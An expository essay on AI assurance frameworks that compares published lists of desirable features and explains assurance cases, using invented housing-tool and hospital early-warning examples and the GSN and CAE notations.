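# Desirable Features of Frameworks for Assuring AI Systems

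## What AI assurance is and what a framework for it contains

AI assurance means establishing and communicating justified confidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has the properties claimed for it. The term comes from accounting, where independent firms check a company's financial information so that outsiders can rely on it, and later spread to cyber security and quality management. Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers have since published many AI assurance frameworks, which set out what to assess, how to assess it, who should do so and what to report.

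A public agency with more applicants for housing help than places to offer might have to decide whether to let an AI tool rank them. The tool's developers report that it predicted need accurately on past cases, but this gives the agency only a little reason for confidence. The past cases may differ from the people who apply now. The tool may do worse for some groups than for others, or caseworkers may follow its ranking even where they know better. The existing procedure may work just as well. A tool that works this year may also go wrong next year when nobody is monitoring it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, applied an assurance framework to a real housing tool that was still being tested at an agency with more than 1,000 employees. Their framework covers questions ranging from whether AI would improve on the status quo to how staff will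 monitor the tool after launch.

### Assurance, testing, audit, certification and risk management

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Communication is easy to neglect. A developer may test a tool thoroughly and rightly trust it, but give the housing agency no way to know that the tool is trustworthy.

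Testing is only part of assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by the two international standards bodies, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For example, a test can measure an AI tool's error rate on past housing cases, but someone must still judge whether that rate is low enough and decide whether to switch the tool on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps. Testing generates data, and evaluation means judging the data against stated criteria. The decision to put a system into service weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Someone outside the test organisation typically makes this decision, so the testers have to hand over reasons as well as results.

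ISO/IEC define an audit as gathering information about an object and determining objectively how far it meets requirements set in advance. An audit is therefore only as good as its requirements. For example, a housing tool could pass an audit that doesn't check how it treats disabled applicants. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the object has met the requirements, though ISO/IEC note that this does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

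Risk management, which means looking for what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it, is harder to separate from assurance. The UK government treats assurance as one component of risk management. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation MITRE, defines AI assurance itself as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk, which makes the two nearly the same. It is still useful to distinguish lowering a risk from giving other people grounds to believe that it is low. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology in this field, says that management frameworks specify what organisations should manage, while assurance turns those requirements into claims, arguments and evidence that outsiders can review.

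Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit, again drawing on accounting. An accounting audit checks a business's statements against the activities they describe, whereas assurance also examines the processes that produced the statements. In their account of AI, audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tend to be punitive, in that they establish where the system breaks norms or rules. Assurance, which can include an audit, examines the process as well as the outcomes, runs throughout the life cycle, and aims to help the people responsible for the system improve it.

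The life cycle here means every stage of a system, from the decision to build it through monitoring to retirement. Kim and colleagues begin it with the "value proposition", where an organisation decides what problem the system should solve and whether AI is worth using. The next stage is problem formulation, where the organisation translates that problem into technical choices. The housing agency, for example, has to define "need" as something a model can predict. The stages that follow are data collection and processing, statistical modelling, testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring.

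Not everyone uses the words this way. ISO/IEC list management systems and processes among the things an auditor may examine, which blurs the contrast between outcomes and process. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "auditing" for outside scrutiny of a leading AI company's whole organisation, throughout development and deployment, which is much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that people often use auditing, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and warns that the terms may lose their meaning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say they chose "assurance" for its proactive and potentially voluntary connotations. Their distinction is partly a proposal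 about terminology, but it matters whatever terms people use, because an assessor who looks only at outcomes after launch will learn late, if at all, that the agency defined housing need badly at the start.

### What assurance is for

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), bases its account of assurance on the gap between how much people trust a system and how much it deserves their trust. In this account, misplaced trust exposes people to risk, and unjustified mistrust deprives them of the benefits of good technology. Families in urgent need may wait longer if the housing agency buys a poor tool after a persuasive sales presentation, or if it rejects a good one because of an alarming story about a different product. Assurance aims for justified trust, so it succeeds when it leads the agency to refuse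 a bad tool.

The other problem is that developers know far more than the people who rely on their systems. The housing tool's developers know which data they used, which tests went badly and which weaknesses they did not fix. The agency sees the product and some figures that the developers selected. Publishing more would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for the most capable systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also point to a conflict of interest, since the company that judges whether its system is safe enough also gains from releasing it. Someone therefore has to obtain the information and put it in a form that its users can act on, which CDEI call the information problem and the communication problem. The company Synoptix, writing in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*,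 adds that an assessor will find it much harder to justify "I know enough" about a system than to say "I know more".

### The parts of a framework

Any assurance framework must specify which properties to assess, what evidence to collect, how to reach a judgement, who assesses the system and what the report contains. These parts are fairly close to the elements of an accounting engagement that CDEI recommend as a model: subject matter, evidence, criteria, a conclusion, and a relationship between the party responsible for the system, the practitioner who assesses it and the user of the result.

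Ward and colleagues identified about 50 documents that contained some assurance scheme and distilled them into 11 categories of possible properties, such as safe, secure and equitable, which are divided into 66 more specific needs. Some of these conflict, so a framework's designers must either choose among them or tell assessors how to choose.

The framework of Kim and colleagues draws its evidence from interviews with people in six roles, from the leaders who set policy to the communities the system affects, and from the system's data, source code, models and documentation. CDEI, following the accountants, ask for evidence that is both sufficient in amount and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Ten thousand test cases from another city might be sufficient for the housing tool but not appropriate.

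Methods of judgement range from strict pass-or-fail rules to graded scales. ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, wants every criterion to be binary and unambiguous. Kim and colleagues instead use a "maturity matrix", a table of good practice. The assessor rates each aspect of the system on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. Binary rules should make it easier for two assessors to reach the same verdict, but they suit some questions badly. CDEI give the example of whether an individual decision is fair in its context, where rules are not enough and somebody has to use judgement.

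The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes three kinds of assessment by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the system checks it. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control also carries out a first-party assessment. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in the system as a user, as the housing agency would if it tested a tool before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department, so it is safer to reserve "third-party" for people outside the organisations that build or deploy the system.

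The report communicates the result to those who need it. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope of the work, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning for them, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommendations. Kim and colleagues grade the whole system on a four-step scale, where the lowest grade means the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. Without that option, an assessor who saw too little would have to guess whether to pass the system. A framework can contain all these parts and still be bad, and several authors have published lists of the features a good one needs.

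### Claims, arguments and evidence

Behind the report lies some chain of reasoning, and specialists have a standard vocabulary for it. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is what people have observed that bears on the claim. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An invented example for the housing tool:

- Claim: when this agency uses version 2 of the tool, the tool will rank no more than 5% of urgent applications as non-urgent.
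- Evidence: on 2,000 past urgent applications that the developers had not used to build it, version 2 ranked 3% as non-urgent.
- Argument: those applications resemble the ones the agency now receives, and caseworkers had labelled their urgency correctly, so the test result is a fair guide to future use.

Most of the ways this could go wrong are in the third line. If a local factory has closed and the applicants have changed, the evidence is still accurate but the claim may be false. Richard and colleagues describe what happens when each element is missing. Claims without evidence give unfounded confidence. When there are no claims to test, testing is unfocused and produces data that satisfy a procedure but don't inform anyone's judgement. Claims and evidence without a sound argument create the appearance of assurance. This last failure worries them most, because nobody has examined whether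 the test results apply to real use.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a given context. Real cases contain many claims. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports lower-level claims, which in turn support the claims above them, up to a single top-level claim. That claim should be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, advises that it identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. "The housing tool is fair" specifies none of these. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, requires a top-level claim, an argument,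 evidence and explicit assumptions, but it sets no requirements for their quality, so meeting the standard does not guarantee a sound case.

### Why AI is harder to assure than ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so a reviewer can in principle work out its behaviour from those rules, whereas a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) argues that generative AI therefore rests on a statistical foundation, so assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. She adds that engineers seldom prove ordinary software correct either, and mostly work until it is good enough for the task. In July 2024, a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems, although the company had validated its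 last code release months earlier.

Specifications are incomplete for all software, and Shaw thinks that AI makes this worse. A system's fitness for its purpose depends heavily on knowledge that nobody writes down. She recalls a chemical plant where moving the monitoring into a central control room gave less control than expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and sounds as they walked around. Little of this kind of knowledge appears in the records used to train AI models. A caseworker's sense of which families are about to lose their homes may be another example.

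An assessor also cannot make up for a vague specification by inspecting the model. Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of the most advanced systems cannot interpret those systems' internal mechanisms. Evaluators mostly choose inputs and observe the outputs, so they can miss failures that appear only after deployment.

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and changes managed by humans, and AI-driven autonomous systems challenge all three assumptions. Developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their behavior. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals through many steps with tools and memory, may change even without an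 update, because what it stores from one session affects the next.

Open-ended use is the remaining difficulty. Testers never try every case, so they need to bound the possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. That is feasible for a tool that ranks housing applications from a fixed form, but much less so for an agent that selects its own sources and tools as it goes. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices, found eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that the properties of agents weaken all eight. Their analysis concerns military command and control, which adds adversaries and time pressure, and excludes simpler machine-learning systems, so the result does not apply to every AI product. For agents, they find that the documented record cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims,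 such as one about a specified set of missions, remain possible if the methods for testing them mature.

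## The published lists of desirable features and the reasons given for them

The published lists of features of good assurance have different purposes. A consultancy wanted a way to assure high-stakes AI, safety engineers wanted to identify the principles that software standards share, and academics wanted methods for outside assessors or for auditors working with large companies. These groups also defend their lists differently, citing accidents, engineering precedent, gaps in earlier work and early trials.

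### Five features and four failings

The engineering consultancy Synoptix proposed five features in its 2025 article for the trade association techUK. In its view, an effective approach to AI assurance is:

- **Argument-based:** it focuses on communicating an assurance argument, with appropriate evidence and justification.
- **Proportionate:** it is flexible enough to direct effort to the areas where the system poses most risk and where stakeholders will tolerate least.
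- **Holistic:** it covers risk across the whole system and its whole life cycle, and it manages change as models, systems and contexts drift.
- **Vertical:** it gives clear information all the way from low-level evidence to high-level claims, so that a reader can trace the argument through every level of the system.
- **Robust:** it gives the senior people responsible for a system evidence and justification with which to defend their decisions.

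"Robust" here describes the assurance. Engineers also call a model robust when it performs well on unusual inputs, but the assurance of such a model may still be weak.

Synoptix reaches this list by criticising existing approaches, including the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, the EU AI Act, the international management standard ISO 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. It says that such approaches have some benefit, but that many do not reflect the scale of the challenge for high-stakes systems. It describes four failings.

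Synoptix uses "translation" for the failing where organisations endorse principles such as fairness but struggle to work out what these require in practice. Their technical checks may deal with some risks without being linked to the principles. Adequacy is the problem of knowing when to stop looking for risks. Risk-based methods identify many risks, but they don't show whether further analysis would find another serious one. On effectiveness, Synoptix doubts that a standard set of controls or a checklist can fit every model, dataset and use. Siloed thinking means each team examines the risks it knows best, so nobody examines the risks that cross between teams, such as a security breach that introduces bias.

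Synoptix does not specify which feature is meant to address which failing, but two of the pairings are easy to infer. Holistic assurance addresses siloed thinking, and vertical assurance addresses the translation problem. Under vertical assurance, a housing agency that promised fairness would have to show which error rates, for which groups of applicants, supported the promise.

Synoptix's five features only partly cover effectiveness. Proportionate assurance lets assessors tailor their effort, and making an argument about one particular system should force them to explain why each control suits it. But neither feature requires anyone to check that the controls work. Kim and colleagues use "effectiveness" in a stricter sense, to mean that using an approach causes the results it is supposed to produce, and none of the five features requires evidence of that.

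Adequacy is the worst fit. Proportionality requires an assessor to work harder on a dangerous system than on a harmless one, but it doesn't specify how much work is enough for either. Robustness provides a rough test of whether the responsible official could defend the decision, but the result depends on how searching the challenge is. Brundage and colleagues address the problem more directly. They want audits of the most advanced AI companies to apply predefined criteria for sufficient evidence, though they add that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set exists yet.

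The four failings also leave parts of the list unexplained. Robustness seems to come from the article's general aim of justified trust. Managing change, which Synoptix includes under "holistic", responds to the rapid pace of model development, which the article discusses separately as a difficulty specific to AI. The features are sensible, but someone could accept all four failings and still draw up a different list.

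Synoptix cites no study or incident to show that the failings are common, and it reports no trial of the features. It also sells assurance. *AI Assurance Platform for Secure, Compliant Innovation*, a page by One Beyond, the software company that built Synoptix's platform, describes a model "linking claims, arguments, risks, and evidence" and quotes Synoptix's technology director on being able to put "our AI assurance offering on the market". Synoptix therefore has a commercial interest in the view that assurance must be argument-based. It may well have held that view before the platform was built, but the view needs support from other sources.

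### Accidents and engineering precedent

Synoptix argues from precedent, pointing to aerospace and defence, where engineers have dealt with these problems for decades, as a source of strong assurance cases. WES's *Synoptix*, a company profile, lists both industries among the sectors the company serves, along with rail, marine and power.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, make a much fuller case from engineering experience. The three researchers, from the University of York, looked for what software safety standards have in common across industries. They arrived at what they call the "4+1" principles, which concern hazards, meaning conditions such as an unintended release of a car's brakes that can lead to an accident:

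- **Principle 1:** define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards in the whole system.
- **Principle 2:** maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
- **Principle 3:** satisfy the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- **Principle 4+1:** establish the other four with a degree of confidence that matches the software's contribution to system risk.

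The last principle has its odd number because it applies to all the others. It decides how much evidence each of them needs.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the principles with accidents and near misses. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and failed to slow down. Its designers had soundly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to stop the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. The software therefore had to detect that the aircraft was on the ground. It released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers only if the weight condition held. The crew had banked the aircraft to allow for an expected crosswind, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel on that side slid over the water without spinning fast enough. Neither condition held, and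 the pilot could not override the software. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The software met its detailed requirements, but these had lost the intent of the original requirement, so testing against them would not have revealed the problem. The same could happen with the housing tool if "give priority to families in urgent need" became "give priority to families with a recorded eviction notice". The tool could follow the second rule and still miss families about to lose their homes without a recorded notice.

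Hawkins and colleagues support the other principles with other cases. For principle 1, they describe infusion pumps whose software could register one keystroke as several, and so deliver 100 millilitres of a drug an hour when the nurse had entered 10. For principle 3, they use the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA probably lost because a software error shut down its engines early, after tests that did not adequately cover false signals from its touchdown sensors. For principle 4, they use a Boeing 777 that gave false warnings and made dangerous autopilot movements after leaving Perth in 2005. A sensor had failed about four years earlier and the software had correctly ignored it, but a restart erased the record of the fault. When the backup sensor also failed, the software went back to using the broken one.

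These cases are better evidence than a general complaint about existing frameworks, because each describes specifically how neglecting a principle contributed to harm. But Hawkins and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count the projects that neglected a principle without an accident, or that observed every principle and still had an accident. The cases therefore show that neglecting a principle can be dangerous, but not how much safety each principle adds.

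The same paper compares the principles with three major standards: DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508, which applies across industries. All three adjust the work to the risk, though they measure risk differently, and all require engineers to trace detailed requirements back to general ones. They are weaker on explaining why the detailed requirements preserve the original intent, which is what went wrong at Warsaw. Of the topics in the principles, the one the standards cover least is analysing hazards that arise within the software itself. So the principles are partly a summary of what the standards agree on and partly a proposal for improving them.

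Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much the standards have contributed to the safety record of these industries. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper, Graydon and Holloway accept that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but say that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Experienced engineers, cautious regulators or slow-changing designs might have contributed as much.

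Civil aviation is an especially awkward precedent for the claim that assurance must be argument-based. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, compliance with DO-178B was for about two decades the primary means of getting regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft. The assurance case behind the standard was implicit, and Holloway set out to write it down for the new edition, DO-178C. Aviation software could therefore build up its good record without each manufacturer having to present an explicit argument of the kind Synoptix recommends. Explicit arguments may still be more necessary for AI, where regulators have no mature standard with decades of reasoning built into it, but that is a reason to depart from aviation practice and cannot be drawn from precedent.

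*Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026), a later article by a Synoptix manager, gives a reason that does not depend on precedent. Cockburn writes that "Testing alone is not an argument", and that neither is a risk register or a pile of policies, because someone still has to combine them into a case that the system is acceptably safe and effective in its context. He also cites research which found that only 25.6% of the digital health technologies in use in NHS organisations in England were fully assured, even though the NHS has safety standards for digital products. This is good evidence that organisations neglect the assurance that standards require, but it does not show whether the fully assured products were safer than the rest.

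### Gaps in earlier tools

Kim and colleagues designed their framework for third-party assessors around five requirements, which they number R1 to R5. An AI assurance framework should:

- **R1:** examine both the process of building the system and the outcomes.
- **R2:** cover the life cycle from end to end, along with the people involved at each stage.
- **R3:** give clear instructions for carrying out the assessment.
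- **R4:** offer concrete recommendations for improvement.
- **R5:** have evidence of its usability and effectiveness.

They justify each requirement by a gap in earlier work. For R1, they cite the AI governance researcher Jakob Mökander, who found that research on auditing organisations' processes and research on auditing the technology were both flourishing, but with little exchange between them. For R3, they cite complaints that many frameworks are too abstract to apply. For R4, they cite a field survey that found only minimal standards for judging AI systems, and add that the standards assessors have since begun to converge on are still broad.

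In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) give figures that support R2 and R5. They searched two academic databases and found 1,313 distinct papers, of which 416 were relevant. After applying their selection criteria, they had 226 tools for responsible AI, such as questionnaires, code and detailed guides. They sorted these by intended user and by the stages of the life cycle each tool addressed. Most served designers and developers working on data and statistical models. Far fewer helped leaders decide whether to build a system, or gave a role to end-users and affected communities. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study was enough to qualify.

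This is the most systematic evidence behind any of the lists, and it lends some support to Synoptix's complaint about siloed thinking. But it is a limited basis for judging frameworks, because Kuehnert and colleagues studied tools, which they distinguish from frameworks, and left out high-level guidance and anything meant for governments. A tool that covers only one stage is also not necessarily defective. The housing agency could use one tool to examine its data and another to monitor the ranking after launch, as long as someone made sure there was no gap between them.

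It also takes a further argument to show that assurance needs a feature missing from the literature. For R5 the argument is easy, because people who rely on an untested method may feel assured without good reason. The argument for R1 is harder. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to establish that a better process causes better outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system later behaves, and treat process and outcome as two incomplete signals of quality.

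Kim and colleagues tried out their framework on the housing tool and on a company's system for tagging business documents, and they interviewed six experts about it. No other list of features comes with such a trial. But the framework was built to meet all five requirements at once, so even a complete success could not have shown which ones mattered. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory. Like Synoptix, they have a link to the assurance business, since part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance services.

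### Lessons from auditing organisations

Another pair of lists concerns ethics-based auditing, a structured process for checking whether the behaviour of a person, organisation or system is consistent with stated principles or norms. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) proposes five criteria as a "gold standard". Auditing should be continuous, with auditors monitoring a system's outputs over time. It should be holistic, treating AI as part of a larger social and technical system and comparing it with the available alternatives. It should be dialectic, meaning that the auditor's role is to ensure that people have asked the right questions. It should be strategic, fitting the organisation's policies and its staff's incentives so that doing the right thing is easy. Lastly, it should be design-driven, with findings feeding back into the system's design.

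The paper is a short commentary and gives only a sentence or two of reasoning for each criterion. With two co-authors, Mökander and Floridi expanded the list to seven in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021). They added "traceable" (assigning responsibilities and documenting decisions) and "accountable" (linking unethical behaviour to proportional sanctions). This longer article draws its criteria from the lessons of earlier tools and frameworks. It calls the criteria aspirational and says an audit is unlikely to satisfy them all at once in practice.

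A year later, Mökander and Floridi (2022) published field evidence in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an external audit of its AI governance. They joined meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. Some of what they saw fits their criteria. They concluded that managers and developers may regard an audit as unnecessary if it duplicates existing controls, which supports the strategic criterion. The audit was also roughly "dialectic", because the auditors asked open-ended questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist, and one of them said the richest information came from listening to the answers and following them up.

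The study also gives an example of the siloed thinking that Synoptix describes. One employee reported that colleagues with years of data protection experience immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. The holistic criterion proved hard to meet because neither AstraZeneca nor its auditors could fully see the data used to train systems the company had bought from suppliers.

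These observations make the criteria more plausible, but they do not show that an audit meeting them leads to better AI. Mökander and Floridi aimed to describe the difficulties of auditing, and did not measure how it affected the behaviour of AI systems. The auditors ran no technical tests on individual models. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses and discusses as a possible source of bias.

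### Where the lists differ

The table compares the lists feature by feature. Its last column combines the five criteria for ethics-based auditing with the two later additions.

| Feature | Synoptix | Hawkins and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Mökander and Floridi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit argument | Argument-based | Implied: evidence must support each principle | No | No |
| Effort matched to risk | Proportionate | Principle 4+1 | No | No |
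| Whole system | Holistic | In part: principle 1 starts from system hazards | R1, R2 | Holistic |
| Whole life cycle | Holistic | Mainly development | R2 | Continuous, design-driven |
| Links from general claims to detail | Vertical | Principle 2 | No | No: "traceable" concerns records and responsibilities |
| Decisions that stand up to challenge | Robust | In part: principle 4+1 | No | No |
| Instructions and recommendations | In part: vertical | No | R3, R4 | In part: design-driven |
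| Fit with incentives and cooperation | No | No | No | Strategic, dialectic |
| Independent assessor | No | Only as a factor in trusting evidence | Assumed, but outside R1 to R5 | Assumed, but outside the criteria |
| Evidence that the method works | No | No | R5 | No |

The four lists agree most broadly on considering the whole system, not just the model. This agreement carries less weight than it would if the lists were independent, because Kim and colleagues draw on Mökander's work for several of their requirements. Synoptix agrees with Hawkins and colleagues on proportionality and on tracing claims, but those shared views also have a common source in safety engineering.

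None of the lists includes independence as an item. Kim and colleagues build their framework for third parties, to avoid conflicts of interest, but they say that a developer's own staff could use it equally well. Mökander and Floridi require the audit to be independent of the audited organisation's day-to-day management, a condition an internal department could meet. Hawkins and colleagues mention independence among the factors that make evidence trustworthy. Synoptix does not mention it, and Cockburn's later article calls for independent expertise only in procedures for people seeking redress after AI has harmed them. The five features alone would allow the housing tool's developer to write the argument, select the evidence and judge the result.

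Synoptix also doesn't require testing the assurance method, an omission that matters more because its list is untested. An assurance case can be well argued, traceable and easy to defend, and still miss faults that a simpler method would have caught. Of all these items, only R5 requires evidence about whether a method misses such faults.

R1 to R5 have the opposite weakness, because they do not require the assessor to give an explicit argument from the evidence to a claim about the system. The housing tool might earn high ratings for its monitoring and its data, but the agency would still need someone to explain why those ratings made the tool safe enough for its own applicants. The requirements also don't mention proportionality, and the framework built on them gives every subcategory equal weight. A tool for tagging business documents therefore gets much the same examination as one that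 helps decide which families receive housing. Some of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested emphasising the framework's use in high-risk settings.

The lists also conflict on standardisation. Synoptix distrusts predefined controls because every system is different. Kim and colleagues want a standard process so that people can compare systems across organisations, and Brundage and colleagues want consistency with enough flexibility to keep up with the technology. A standard list of questions makes it harder for a developer to choose only flattering ones, but an assessor who keeps to the list may miss a weakness peculiar to one system. Independence similarly conflicts with the dialectic criterion, under which auditors and system owners work out methods together. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* recognises that auditors might then be too lenient with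 their clients, and proposes that auditors and system owners both lose their licences when a system fails.

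## Assurance built on an explicit argument

Only Synoptix makes an explicit argument a separate feature, but safety engineers have spent decades working out how to write one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the safety case to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. After Piper Alpha, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. Engineers now also write them for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices.

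Much of the theory comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied practical reasoning in the 1950s. In his account, evidence supports a claim only with the help of a further statement, the warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of hearing a knock and concluding that your friend is very likely at the door. The knock is your evidence, and the warrant is that your friend is due at this time. You say "very likely" because somebody else might have knocked. Most safety arguments likewise make a claim probable without proving it, and new information can overturn them.

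### Building the case

Tim Kelly, one of the researchers behind the "4+1" principles of software safety, devised a six-step method that many engineers still use:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms and the context in which it should hold.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it, such as dealing with each hazard in turn.
4. State what the strategy relies on, including any assumptions and the reason why it is adequate.
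5. Carry out the strategy by writing subclaims, and repeat the steps for each of them.
6. When evidence can support a claim directly, cite the evidence and stop.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but if a system has four hazards and the case addresses only three, the top-level claim may be false even if every subclaim is true.

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads patients' vital signs and blood results from their electronic records every hour and flags anyone likely to become seriously ill. Specialist nurses then review the flagged patients. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) The top-level claim is that using version 4 of the tool to select patients for extra review is acceptably safe on this hospital's adult medical wards.

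The context specifies how staff will use the tool, which adds reviews to the ward nurses' usual checks without replacing them. It also defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the hospital has made the risk from each identified hazard as low as is reasonably practicable, and gives the targets that the hospital's clinicians and safety engineers think meet this standard.

The strategy is to deal with every hazard in the hospital's hazard log. Nurses, doctors and engineers compiled the log together and found three. The tool might miss a patient. The review team might arrive too late, perhaps because false alarms keep it busy. Ward nurses might also check unflagged patients less often because they trust the tool. Meeting all three targets is enough for the top-level claim only if the log is complete, so the case states this as an assumption. The rest of the case fits in a table:

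| Subclaim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90% of patients who become seriously ill, four hours or more in advance | Among 5,000 past patients, it flagged 276 of the 300 who became seriously ill (92%) in time | The patients came from the same wards, and the developers had not used their records to build the tool | The tool will receive the same information on the wards as it did in the test |
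| The team reviews at least 95% of flagged patients within an hour | In a four-week trial, it reviewed 97% within an hour | The trial included nights, weekends and false alarms | Staffing will stay at the level of the trial |
| Ward nurses check unflagged patients as often as before | Ward records show no fall in checks during the trial | The trial took place on the same wards with the same staff | Nurses will behave the same way after the trial |

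### The gap that a checklist would miss

A checklist for this tool might ask whether the developers tested it on local patients, whether it met its accuracy target, whether staff had training and whether the hospital had a procedure for responding to flags. The hospital could truthfully answer yes to every question.

But the assumption in the first row is false. In the past records, each reading carries the time when a nurse took it, and the testers gave the readings to the tool in that order. On night shifts, nurses on several wards write readings on paper and enter them at the end of the shift, so the tool would receive them hours late. When the hospital repeats the test using only the readings that staff had entered by each hour, the tool flags 216 of the 300 patients in time, or 72%. The trial did not reveal this problem because it measured what happened after a flag and did not count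 the patients the tool missed.

The original test result was accurate, but the step from that result to the claim was mistaken. Someone who has to write that step down may well ask whether conditions on the wards match those in the test. A checklist could include a question about late readings, but only after somebody had thought of it. Writing out the argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it either, because a hurried author could write "the test data are representative" and move on.

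Hawkins therefore adds a search for challenges to Kelly's method. After each round of subclaims, the developers look for significant reasons why the argument might fail, before any independent reviewer sees it. A challenge can rebut a claim by giving evidence that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence does not support it. The late readings undercut the first subclaim, and the repeated test then rebuts it. Safety engineers often call such reasons for doubt "defeaters".

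Hawkins gives developers five ways to respond to a challenge, all of which the hospital could use:

- Rebut the challenge. If someone worries that ward staff could switch off the flags, the supplier can show that they have no way to do so.
- Change the system or the argument. The hospital could buy bedside devices that send readings immediately, or limit the claim to wards that already have them.
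- Give reasons for confidence in a doubtful part of the case. For the hazard log, the hospital can explain who compiled it and how others reviewed it.
- Show that people are using the system as the case assumes. Rotas and audits can show whether the review team still has enough staff.
- Monitor for evidence that would overturn the case. The hospital can count the patients who become seriously ill without a flag.

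In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the hazard log initially lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the developers search for challenges, they find that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials, so they add a fourth hazard and a claim about it. Hawkins also recommends keeping the reasons for confidence separate from the main argument about risk. Authors who mix the two tend to produce long, rambling cases in which readers cannot find the explanation of how the design prevents harm.

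### Two notations

An assurance case can be ordinary prose, but engineers often draw it as a tree descending from the top-level claim. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this purpose in the 1990s. GSN uses the term "goal" for a claim and "solution" for a reference to evidence, and has separate symbols for strategies, context, assumptions and justifications. In a GSN diagram of the hospital case, the top-level goal would lead down to the strategy of dealing with each hazard, then to the three subclaims, and finally to the test and trial results. A dotted arrow can show a challenge, and a cross marks a challenge that the developers have defeated.

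The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe Adelard's approach in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. CAE has fewer kinds of symbol and its diagrams are easier for a newcomer to read, but GSN makes assumptions easier to spot. In CAE, the hospital's reasoning about hazards would go into an "argument" box between the top-level claim and the subclaims. The choice of notation matters less than what people write in the boxes, and Hawkins thinks the existing notations already provide everything a good case needs.

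### From safety to ethics

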